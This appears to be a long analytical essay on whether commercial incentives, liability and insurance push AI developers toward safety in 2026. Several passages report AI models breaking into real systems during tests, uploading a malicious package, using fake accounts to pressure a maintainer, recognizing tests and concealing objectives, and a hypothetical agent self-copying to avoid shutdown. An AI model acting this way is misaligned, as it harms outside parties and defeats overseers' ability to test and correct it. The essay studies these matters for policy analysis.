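After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own past cybersecurity tests. It found three cases in which Claude models had got into real systems outside the test, and it disclosed a fourth by September 9. Someone had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library.

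In its September assessment, Anthropic judged the models' behavior misaligned because they had discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. Anthropic could have put all the blame on the setup, since it had told the models they were in a simulation.

北京商报 reports that two of the affected companies had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. Anthropic could probably have kept quiet for some time, so this is the best evidence in 2026 of a company correcting itself without being caught. But disclosure also served Anthropic's interests, because it was preparing to sell shares and a later leak would have damaged it more than an early admission. OpenAI's disclosure had also made it easier to admit to something similar. In August, Meta reported that a model it was developing had hacked an outside system because of a testing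 contractor's mistake (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026)).

Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability, froze the settings in some training environments, and paused nonessential training. If each engineer costs $1 million a year, the move costs $150 million a year, or about half a percent of the $30 billion in annual revenue that Anthropic reported in April. The true cost is higher, because those engineers would otherwise have been building products to sell.

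The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also reported that in one of its tests in July a Claude model submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. No harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". When the institute repeated the test, newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested. The drop in attacks may mean that the models behave better, or only that they recognize tests more often.

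### Anthropic's narrower promise

Anthropic's response to the break-ins followed a change in its main safety policy. In 2023 the company published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models by level of danger and set safeguards for each level. Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if the safeguards were not ready.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this policy with a version that separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It moved several of the strictest safeguards into the second group. Anthropic now commits to delaying a model mainly when it has a clear lead over rivals and thinks the risk of catastrophe is significant. In exchange, it promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models and, in some cases, to have outsiders review them.

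Anthropic explained that it had proved hard to tell whether a model had reached a dangerous level, and that governments had done much less about AI safety than it had hoped. It also said that one company could not manage some safeguards alone, such as protecting a model from theft by a foreign government. Its main argument was that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the world might end up less safe.

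This argument may be correct, and a company indifferent to profit could make it too. But it is also the most convenient argument for a company under commercial pressure, and Anthropic itself judges whether its rivals are careless and how far ahead it is. The policy resembles the race models in the last section, in which the leading team is only as careful as its lead allows. When several companies are level, as OpenAI and Anthropic were for much of 2026, the condition for one of them to delay on its own may never be met.

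Critics think this was the latest of several retreats. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Anthropic had already quietly dropped commitments to plan for pauses and to define the next level of danger before training models at the current one. It also accuses the company of opposing some regulation in private while supporting oversight in public, and concludes that the company's real purpose is commercial. Anthropic explained the latest change openly in February, so the charge of secrecy is weaker for that change than for the earlier ones.

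In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report and said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards described there. Days later, OpenAI announced its two-week pause. Axios called this a reversal of roles, since Anthropic had usually been the more cautious of the two in public. But Anthropic may have had less need to pause because its safeguards were better.

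### Asking everyone to slow down

By September the heads of both companies wanted a slowdown that included their competitors. Dario Amodei published an essay, *We must pace the frontier*, asking developers to coordinate on slowing AI progress. He warned the same month that within six to twelve months AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents that could take over the whole internet. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported the call. At a staff meeting, he had also discussed the idea of OpenAI and rival labs voluntarily pausing together, though agreement might be hard to reach.

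If a chief executive thinks his own product could be this dangerous and still wants his rivals to stop first, commercial self-interest is not restraining his company enough by his own standards. This strongly supports the critics. It also counts against Barnett's suggestion that the main problem is ignorance, since these leaders say competition keeps them from slowing down.

OpenAI made the same case in more detail in late 2026. It has promised to develop voluntary standards with other labs, with or without government support, and wants countries to agree on when development "should slow or stop" (OpenAI). *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a plan to set limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. At each limit, developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before going further. OpenAI says its own pause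 hurt its competitive position. It has not said exactly where the limits should be or how developers would show that their safeguards are adequate.

Companies might call for coordination because they risk little by asking for something that won't happen. OpenAI did stop some work on its own and has since published measurements of its models' progress that others could use to set limits, and both facts count against this explanation. But neither company has offered to stop for long if the others refuse.

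Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, explains why a long pause would be so hard. Goldman Sachs expects the industry to spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years, or about $27 billion a week. To earn a return on this money, companies need better models than their competitors. Customers can also switch to models that anyone can download, which are often cheaper to run. A company can easily absorb a delay of a few weeks, but it might not be able to absorb a pause long enough to solve a difficult research problem, because it would still be spending on data centers while it had nothing new to sell.

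The government could remove this problem by making every American developer follow the same rules. But Trump wrote on social media that "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" and said he would not slow the industry down. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts, told Mills that he does not believe developers can scale up AI safely. He wants companies to stop using their computing power to improve their models.

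### Who checks the companies

A company that judges its own safety may be swayed by what it would like to be true. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right. But METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards would prevent one.

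METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, and after seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, it thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. This supports critics who worry about hidden faults. A company that relies on its models' limited capabilities for safety also loses some of that protection each time it makes a better model.

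Anthropic deserves some credit for the review, since it gave METR the unflattering examples. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate the Hugging Face attack and publish their findings. No law made customers demand this. But Mills reports doubts about such evaluators' independence, because some have close ties to the industry and share investors and funders with it.

On October 9, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation had found they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

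The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

A company with valuable secrets needs rules about what employees tell outsiders, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether these three broke them. Either way, employees who believe they could lose their jobs for speaking too freely to an evaluator will tell evaluators less. Employees are also one of the few groups who can see harm to outsiders before it happens and have some power over the company.

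Leaving does not necessarily solve the problem either. Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety and resigned in September. According to The State of AI, he told The Wall Street Journal that Anthropic's safety work was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving ahead.

### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic's October IPO filing shows which parts of the problem the company thinks could cost its owners money. Its risk warnings run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing (Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). They fill 93 pages, compared with 38 for SpaceX, which also develops AI.

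Several of the warnings concern misalignment directly. Anthropic tells investors that misalignment or a tendency toward self-preservation could lead increasingly autonomous AI to "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". It also says its models might develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place.

Anthropic's models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behavior. Nolan reports that the company warns its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". Its customers and investors would then also be less able to see misalignment, so Anthropic's commercial reason to fix it may weaken as the problem becomes more serious.

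The State of AI points out that warnings of catastrophe used to carry little downside for Anthropic. They set it apart from other labs and helped it attract employees such as Coxon. The company can be held legally responsible for the same warnings when they appear in a filing, so they are harder to dismiss as advertising, even if some serve mainly to protect it from lawsuits.

Shareholders can use these warnings to decide how much to pay, but people who will never own the shares get no prospectus. Prospectuses for investors came out of the railway manias, and Chakravorti argues that AI needs a second kind, written for the public.

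### Whether the leaders are after money

All sides in this debate assume that firms mostly pursue profit. One objection is that the people who run the leading AI companies have other motives. If so, what they did in 2026 is weak evidence about the effects of commercial self-interest.

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, argues against the popular view that AI companies talk about catastrophe to raise their share prices or get governments to ban their smaller competitors. He points out that Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, when he did not work in technology and OpenAI and Anthropic did not exist. Many experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, more than half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent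 loss of power.

This is convincing evidence that the leaders did not invent their fears to sell shares. It is less clear how much those fears affect what their companies do. In 2017 Amodei, then at OpenAI, hired Page Hedley as a policy adviser. Hedley proposed a coalition of labs to avoid a dangerous race. He told The New Yorker that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win. Alexander thinks the business side usually won such arguments. In late 2026, Brockman put his name to OpenAI's proposal for shared limits, so either his views changed or the danger had become harder to ignore.

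If the leaders act from conviction, the optimists lose some of their best evidence. Anthropic told companies about break-ins the companies had not noticed, but a firm with the same finances and more indifferent leaders might have said nothing. The same goes for OpenAI's pauses. Showing that self-interest is enough would require similar conduct from companies whose leaders think the danger is imaginary.

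The critics' case is also weaker for firms with worried founders, because the capped-loss calculation assumes that owners care only about money and will underestimate what such founders spend. Some of the alarming results in the last section apply better to companies that copy the leading companies than to the leading companies themselves.

AI labs can end up in a race even if their leaders are not greedy. Suppose two labs are level, and each leader thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe if their own lab builds the first very powerful AI and a 20% chance if the other does. Both think the risk would fall to 2% if the two labs took several more years. A leader who cares only about preventing a catastrophe will still not stop alone, because they think that would raise the risk from 10% to 20%. So both continue, each believing that this makes the world safer, and at least one of them is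 wrong about the other. Good intentions make an agreement to slow down easier to reach, but the labs still need one.

The people who leave AI companies are often those who are very worried about the technology, so the companies are left with fewer employees who would give up profit to make it safer. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions by resigning from Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern AI, left Google in 2023 so that he could warn the public.

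## Whether liability and insurance can return the missing costs to firms

Some people accept that firms neglect the risk of disasters because others bear most of the cost, but they still want to rely on self-interest, with the law making firms pay a larger share. Suing a firm afterwards isn't enough, because a disaster can cost more than the firm is worth. They therefore propose charging the firm in advance, making its rivals pay too, or requiring it to buy insurance.

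### Damages for near misses

Weil wants courts to charge AI developers for risking a disaster, even if it doesn't happen. Suppose an AI agent at a drug company copies itself to an outside server so that nobody can shut it down, and the company spends $2 million on the cleanup. Ordinary damages would make the developer repay the $2 million. Weil would add punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, because the same fault could have led to a disaster too large for anyone to pay for. Hanson's 2023 proposal for extra damages has the same aim.

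These payments could close the gap in Ball's example, where a firm worth $800 billion (V) risks a $5 trillion disaster (H). Suppose there are n near misses for every disaster, and safety spending reduces both in the same proportion. If the firm pays D for each near miss, it will act as though a disaster would cost it V + n·D. It spends as much as society wants when this equals H, so the right payment is

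D = (H − V)/n

| Near misses per disaster | Damages needed for each one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | $4.2 billion |
| 100 | $42 billion |
| 10 | $420 billion |
| 5 | $840 billion, more than the firm is worth |

With 100 near misses per disaster, the firm would raise its yearly safety spending from $2.8 billion to $6.4 billion, and the yearly risk of disaster would fall from 0.25% to 0.04%. It would have a near miss about once every 25 years and pay an average of $1.7 billion a year in damages.

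With only five near misses per disaster, the firm could not afford the damages, and the cap on its losses would matter again. For extinction, if the deaths of all 340 million Americans count as a loss of $3.4 quadrillion, the firm could afford the right payments only if there were more than 4,000 near misses per extinction.

Weil accepts that his method fails if a risk gives no warning. An AI that behaved well until it was strong enough to resist correction would cause no near misses, so its developer would pay nothing until it was too late. He also worries that developers may move to countries with weaker liability laws. Treaties could help by requiring countries to enforce each other's court judgments. He doubts that the threat of lawsuits would restrain governments, which often have legal immunity and whose officials care more about politics than about damages.

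American law would also have to change. A victim normally has to prove negligence by identifying a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take, and courts do not count deciding not to build the system as one. Weil prefers strict liability, under which the developer pays even if it was careful. This rule often applies to people who use explosives. Punitive damages currently require malice or recklessness, and no court has based them on harm that never happened. Legislators could make these changes before the first accident, but courts have to wait for a case.

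Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that juries could set the right damages for near misses. A jury that thought there were 10 near misses per disaster would award ten times as much as one that thought there were 100. A developer facing such unpredictable awards might decide that good lawyers were a more reliable investment than safety research.

Trout would instead have the government charge developers a fee for each large training run, based on its estimated risk. Experts, including the developers, would estimate the risk in a regular survey. They would also predict each other's answers, and would earn more for answers that turned out to be more common than predicted. In theory, this rewards honesty. Developers would still want to make their own risk look small, so the government could ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee.

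The fees would help pay for safety research. If several developers contributed to the same project, the government would add money according to a formula that favors wide support. The government would add $2 billion if five developers gave $100 million each, but nothing if one developer gave $500 million.

This scheme doesn't depend on near misses or on survivors bringing a lawsuit, but it does need a credible estimate of the risk, and experts' estimates of extinction risk range from zero to more than half. If the yearly chance of extinction were only 0.01%, a fee that covered the full expected cost of American deaths would be $340 billion a year. The fee would work as a ban, because it is more than ten times the annualized revenue Anthropic reported in April 2026.

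### A reason to hide small failures

A developer facing large penalties for near misses can save money by making its AI safer or by making near misses less visible. Weil concedes that a developer might eliminate small accidents without doing much about large ones. He would therefore have courts award higher damages when the cheapest way to prevent the small accident would also have reduced the risk of disaster. That helps if judges can tell which faults are related, but researchers still disagree about which ones are.

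The penalties might also discourage firms from admitting near misses. In 2026 Anthropic told outside companies that its models had broken into their systems, and two of them had not noticed. If each admission could have cost $42 billion, a firm that cared only about profit would have kept quiet. If one in four hidden near misses eventually came to light, the penalty for a discovered one would have to exceed $168 billion to make admitting it cheaper than hiding it.

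A law could reward firms for reporting. American pilots can report their own mistakes to a system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for accidental violations they report promptly. For AI, a discount on damages for firms that report would weaken the incentive the damages create, but most of the reduction in risk would remain. If honest developers paid half the damages in the example above, the yearly risk would be 0.07%, compared with 0.04% at the full rate and 0.25% with no damages. A discount that got firms to report would probably be worth the added risk.

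### Making rivals pay the rest

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes making the other leading developers pay whatever damages a bankrupt one could not. American states already do something similar with insurance companies. If one fails, the others in the state cover its customers' claims. Each developer's share would depend on its riskiness, estimated from factors such as the computing power it uses and its AI revenue, so a safer firm would owe less.

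Suppose five developers are each worth $800 billion, and one causes a $5 trillion disaster. That developer could pay 16% of the damage. All five together could pay 80%, but this would ruin all of them.

The proposal gives a developer a stake in its rivals' safety, but no more to lose from its own disaster, which would ruin it either way. The $2 billion research project discussed earlier would make all five developers safer. A developer that paid for it alone would save its owners only $0.8 billion without shared liability, but $4 billion with it, because a rival's disaster would then ruin that developer too. It would therefore pay for the project and want its rivals to use the results. For this reason, Friedman expects firms to share alignment methods and agree on safety standards and outside audits. He would exempt such agreements from competition law.

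But shared liability could also make a race more dangerous. In the earlier example of two labs deciding whether to launch, if one lab's disaster would ruin both, a lab that expected its rival to launch did better to launch too. Shared liability would put labs in that position more often, so Friedman's proposal would work best where labs can see what their rivals are doing and have some way to stop them.

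Firms may take more risks if their rivals share the cost. Friedman's simplest answer is that rivals would pay only after the responsible firm had run out of money. He is not sure this is always wise, because the bankrupt firm might have been close to an important safety discovery, or a less careful company might buy its technology. The other firms could instead lend the responsible firm the money.

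His proposal also depends on ordinary liability law. If courts seldom hold the first firm responsible, its rivals will seldom owe anything.

The American nuclear industry has tried something similar. Since 1975, every operator has had to help pay for a major accident at any other operator's plant, with the money due after the accident. Trout points out that operators set up a serious system for policing one another only after an accident had happened. This is just one case, but it suggests that firms can easily ignore a large bill that might never arrive.

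### What an insurer would change

Insurance turns a rare, enormous loss into a yearly premium. It can also make firms careless, because the insurer pays for their accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. To limit it, insurers inspect their customers, charge risky ones more, and refuse to cover those that won't take precautions. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when these efforts reduce risk more than moral hazard increases it. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, though he says it did not fund the research.

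He finds that insurers are most useful against rare disasters that hurt third parties. If a product harms its buyers, competition already gives the firm a reason to fix it, so the insurer can add little. Studies of pollution fit this pattern. Insurance for small, frequent pollution has had a weak effect or made firms more careless, while insurance for large accidents, such as leaks from underground storage tanks, seems to have made firms safer.

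Trout gives several reasons why AI developers neglect catastrophic risks. Customers reward a developer for stopping its chatbot from inventing facts, but not for preventing a disaster that may never happen. A startup that spends more than it earns is more likely to fail from falling behind competitors than from a lawsuit over a catastrophe. People often treat very small probabilities as zero, especially in young industries that have never had a disaster. The developer most willing to race ahead is also likely to be the one that most underestimates the danger.

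As evidence, he cites reports of companies rushing tests for dangerous abilities, and OpenAI's decision to disband the team preparing to control superhuman AI. In a survey of machine learning researchers, about 70% wanted safety research to have higher priority. This is weaker evidence about catastrophes, because "safety research" can mean many things. But fewer respondents wanted "much more" priority for it when the survey's examples included everyday problems such as biased decisions.

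Trout used to argue that the main reason to require insurance was that developers could not pay for their disasters, but he has changed his mind. No company seems to have more than about $20 billion of cover, which is small compared with the value of the largest developers. In Ball's example, adding $20 billion to the $800 billion already at stake would increase yearly safety spending by only about $50 million, or less than 2%.

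So the benefit would have to come from what insurers demand. The same arithmetic limits those demands, because an insurer with $20 billion at stake would gain only 10 cents from the first dollar spent on the precautions in the example. It would insist only on much cheaper ones. But some cheap precautions matter a lot. Anthropic's models got into outside systems because someone had left a test environment connected to the internet, and an insurer's inspector might have caught that.

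Trout thinks a badly designed insurance requirement would achieve little. If it covered many companies and many kinds of harm, with a limit of around $100 million, insurers would compete on price and wait to see what claims came in. The largest developers would use captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company and are not independent of it. He would instead require only the few leading developers to buy at least $2 billion of cover for specific catastrophes, without the usual exclusions, and would bar them from using captives.

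Nobody sells such a policy. Insurers told Trout that cover of a few hundred million dollars might cost 6–10% of the limit each year, and he expects few offers above $500 million. If an insurer did offer $2 billion at the top rate, the premium would be $200 million a year. He would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. If they refused, the government could require insurance companies to provide the cover jointly, probably at a higher price.

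A single insurer for the whole industry would benefit from any safety research it paid for, because all the developers would be its customers. But under negligence law it might also have an incentive to keep standards low. Courts often judge a firm by comparing it with the rest of its industry, so if every developer takes few precautions, an insurer can defend them all more easily. Trout thinks strict liability would remove that incentive.

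### Pricing a disaster without precedent

Insurers usually set prices from past claims, and there are no past claims for an AI catastrophe. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor, and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, doubt that insurers could price AI risks in a way that rewards careful developers. They point to cyber insurance, where insurers struggled for years to tell which customers were well protected.

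Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that insurers have priced rare disasters before. By the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in every 400 years of running a reactor. A government report at the time gave a figure of once in 20,000 years. The insurers' estimate proved roughly right, even though they had little data.

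He also argues that crude prices are better than none. Suppose an insurer can't tell a careful developer from a careless one and charges both according to how widely customers use their models. The developers would have no extra reason to take precautions, but they would have a reason to grow more slowly. Too much AI capacity was one of the main problems in Pinter's economic model, so slower growth could still help.

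The nuclear comparison is only partly encouraging, because reactor designs change slowly while developers release new AI models every few months. Trout says insurers could test AI systems more cheaply than nuclear plants by deliberately trying to make the systems misbehave. But some models already recognize tests, so an insurer could charge a low premium for a model that behaves well only when tested.

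Insurers also handle unforeseen risks badly. After the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001, which cost them $32.5 billion, many stopped covering terrorism or strictly limited their coverage, and the government had to step in. Trout thinks governments should require insurers to work through possible AI disasters in advance, so that they at least know what they are covering.

No insurer can pay for human extinction. Trout responds that some precautions against smaller disasters would also make extinction less likely. That is plausible for better containment and monitoring, but less so if a model waits to act until nobody can stop it.

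### Industries that policed themselves

Developers may have a commercial reason to police one another even without a new law, because an accident at one can bring public anger and strict rules on all of them. This happened in nuclear power after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979. American operators realized that they were, in a phrase from the time, "hostages of each other", and they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect plants, grade them and spread good practice.

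The institute mostly relied on peer pressure, but it also had stronger sanctions. Operators had to be members to get coverage from the industry's mutual insurer, and the institute's inspections came to affect their premiums. It once passed damaging information about an operator to the federal regulator, and the operator's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. According to Trout, serious safety incidents have fallen by more than a factor of ten, while plants have produced more power. The regulator also became stricter after the accident, so the institute isn't responsible for all of the improvement.

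The chemical industry tried a weaker version after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Canadian chemical companies created a program called Responsible Care the next year, and the main American trade association adopted it in 1988. Members promised to follow codes on pollution, accident prevention and other matters, but at first no outsider checked whether they did.

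Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the American program in a 2000 paper that compared each plant's toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996 with those of similar plants. They found no sign that joining had helped, and members improved more slowly than nonmembers. They concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, because companies can join for the reputation and leave the work to others. Companies were not assigned to the program at random, so members may have differed from nonmembers in ways the comparison missed.

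In 2013, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found that membership in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, did not reduce pollution but cut accidents at members' plants by about two-thirds. An explosion makes the news and embarrasses the whole industry, while slightly higher emissions attract little attention. If AI companies behaved the same way, they would work together to prevent obvious accidents and do less about hidden misalignment.

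AI companies would also find cooperation harder than nuclear operators did. Most American power companies in 1979 had a local monopoly, so helping another operator lost them no customers. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, staff and investors, and sharing a safety method may reveal something about how a model works. The leading developers have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but Trout thinks it is still very far from resembling the nuclear institute.

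### Insurance and liability law in late 2026

Insurers are moving away from AI risk. For years most business policies did not mention AI, so they covered AI losses by default, an arrangement lawyers call "silent AI". Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, explains that this worries insurers because one faulty AI system inspecting goods on a production line could pass thousands of defective products before anyone noticed, which would lead to thousands of claims at once.

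In January 2026 ISO, which drafts standard American insurance policies, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation "arising out of" generative AI. Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, reports that a review of state filings had found 2,369 records of such exclusions in force across 49 states by mid-2026. That count doesn't show how many businesses lost cover. A lawyer told Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, that the new exclusions had set off a boom, but that their reach might stay unclear until customers renewed their policies.

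Some British insurers are instead writing explicit AI cover into their policies, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four policies to build a strong American market. Allen wants insurance to speed up the use of AI, whereas Trout's strict requirement might sometimes slow it down. The market he proposes would not necessarily lead anyone to inspect the leading developers.

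Those developers already pay for some harm themselves. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, notes that insurance did not fully cover Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. In some cases, the company has also promised to cover other parties' losses without limit. These promises shift more of the cost of harm to Anthropic, but it cannot pay more than the company is worth.

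In the United States, liability for AI still rests mainly on ordinary state law. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to bring product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide, but the parties settled in January 2026, before trial. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and protects whistleblowers. Its fines go up to $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a leading developer. In 2024 the governor vetoed a tougher bill that would have made it clearer when developers were liable for certain catastrophes.

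The law may still help by making failures harder to hide. Trout says that after cyberattacks, insurers have sometimes sent in lawyers who keep investigators' findings even from the company that was attacked, so that the findings can't become evidence of negligence. He says laws requiring companies to disclose data breaches have led cyber insurers and their customers to put more effort into preventing harm.

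The European Union has gone further on compensation with its new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from December 9, 2026, and treats software, including AI, as a product. People can claim for death, injury, damaged property or lost data without proving that the maker was careless. But companies can't claim for their own losses, and the rules cover only products that a firm has put on the market or into use. Hugging Face would probably have no claim under the directive for the July 2026 attack, because it is a company and OpenAI's agents were still in testing.

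Neither law includes near-miss damages, shared liability or compulsory insurance. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?*, reports that in November Anthropic delayed training its next model and called for mandatory checks on AI. Unlike liability, such checks would restrain a developer even if no court could make it pay.
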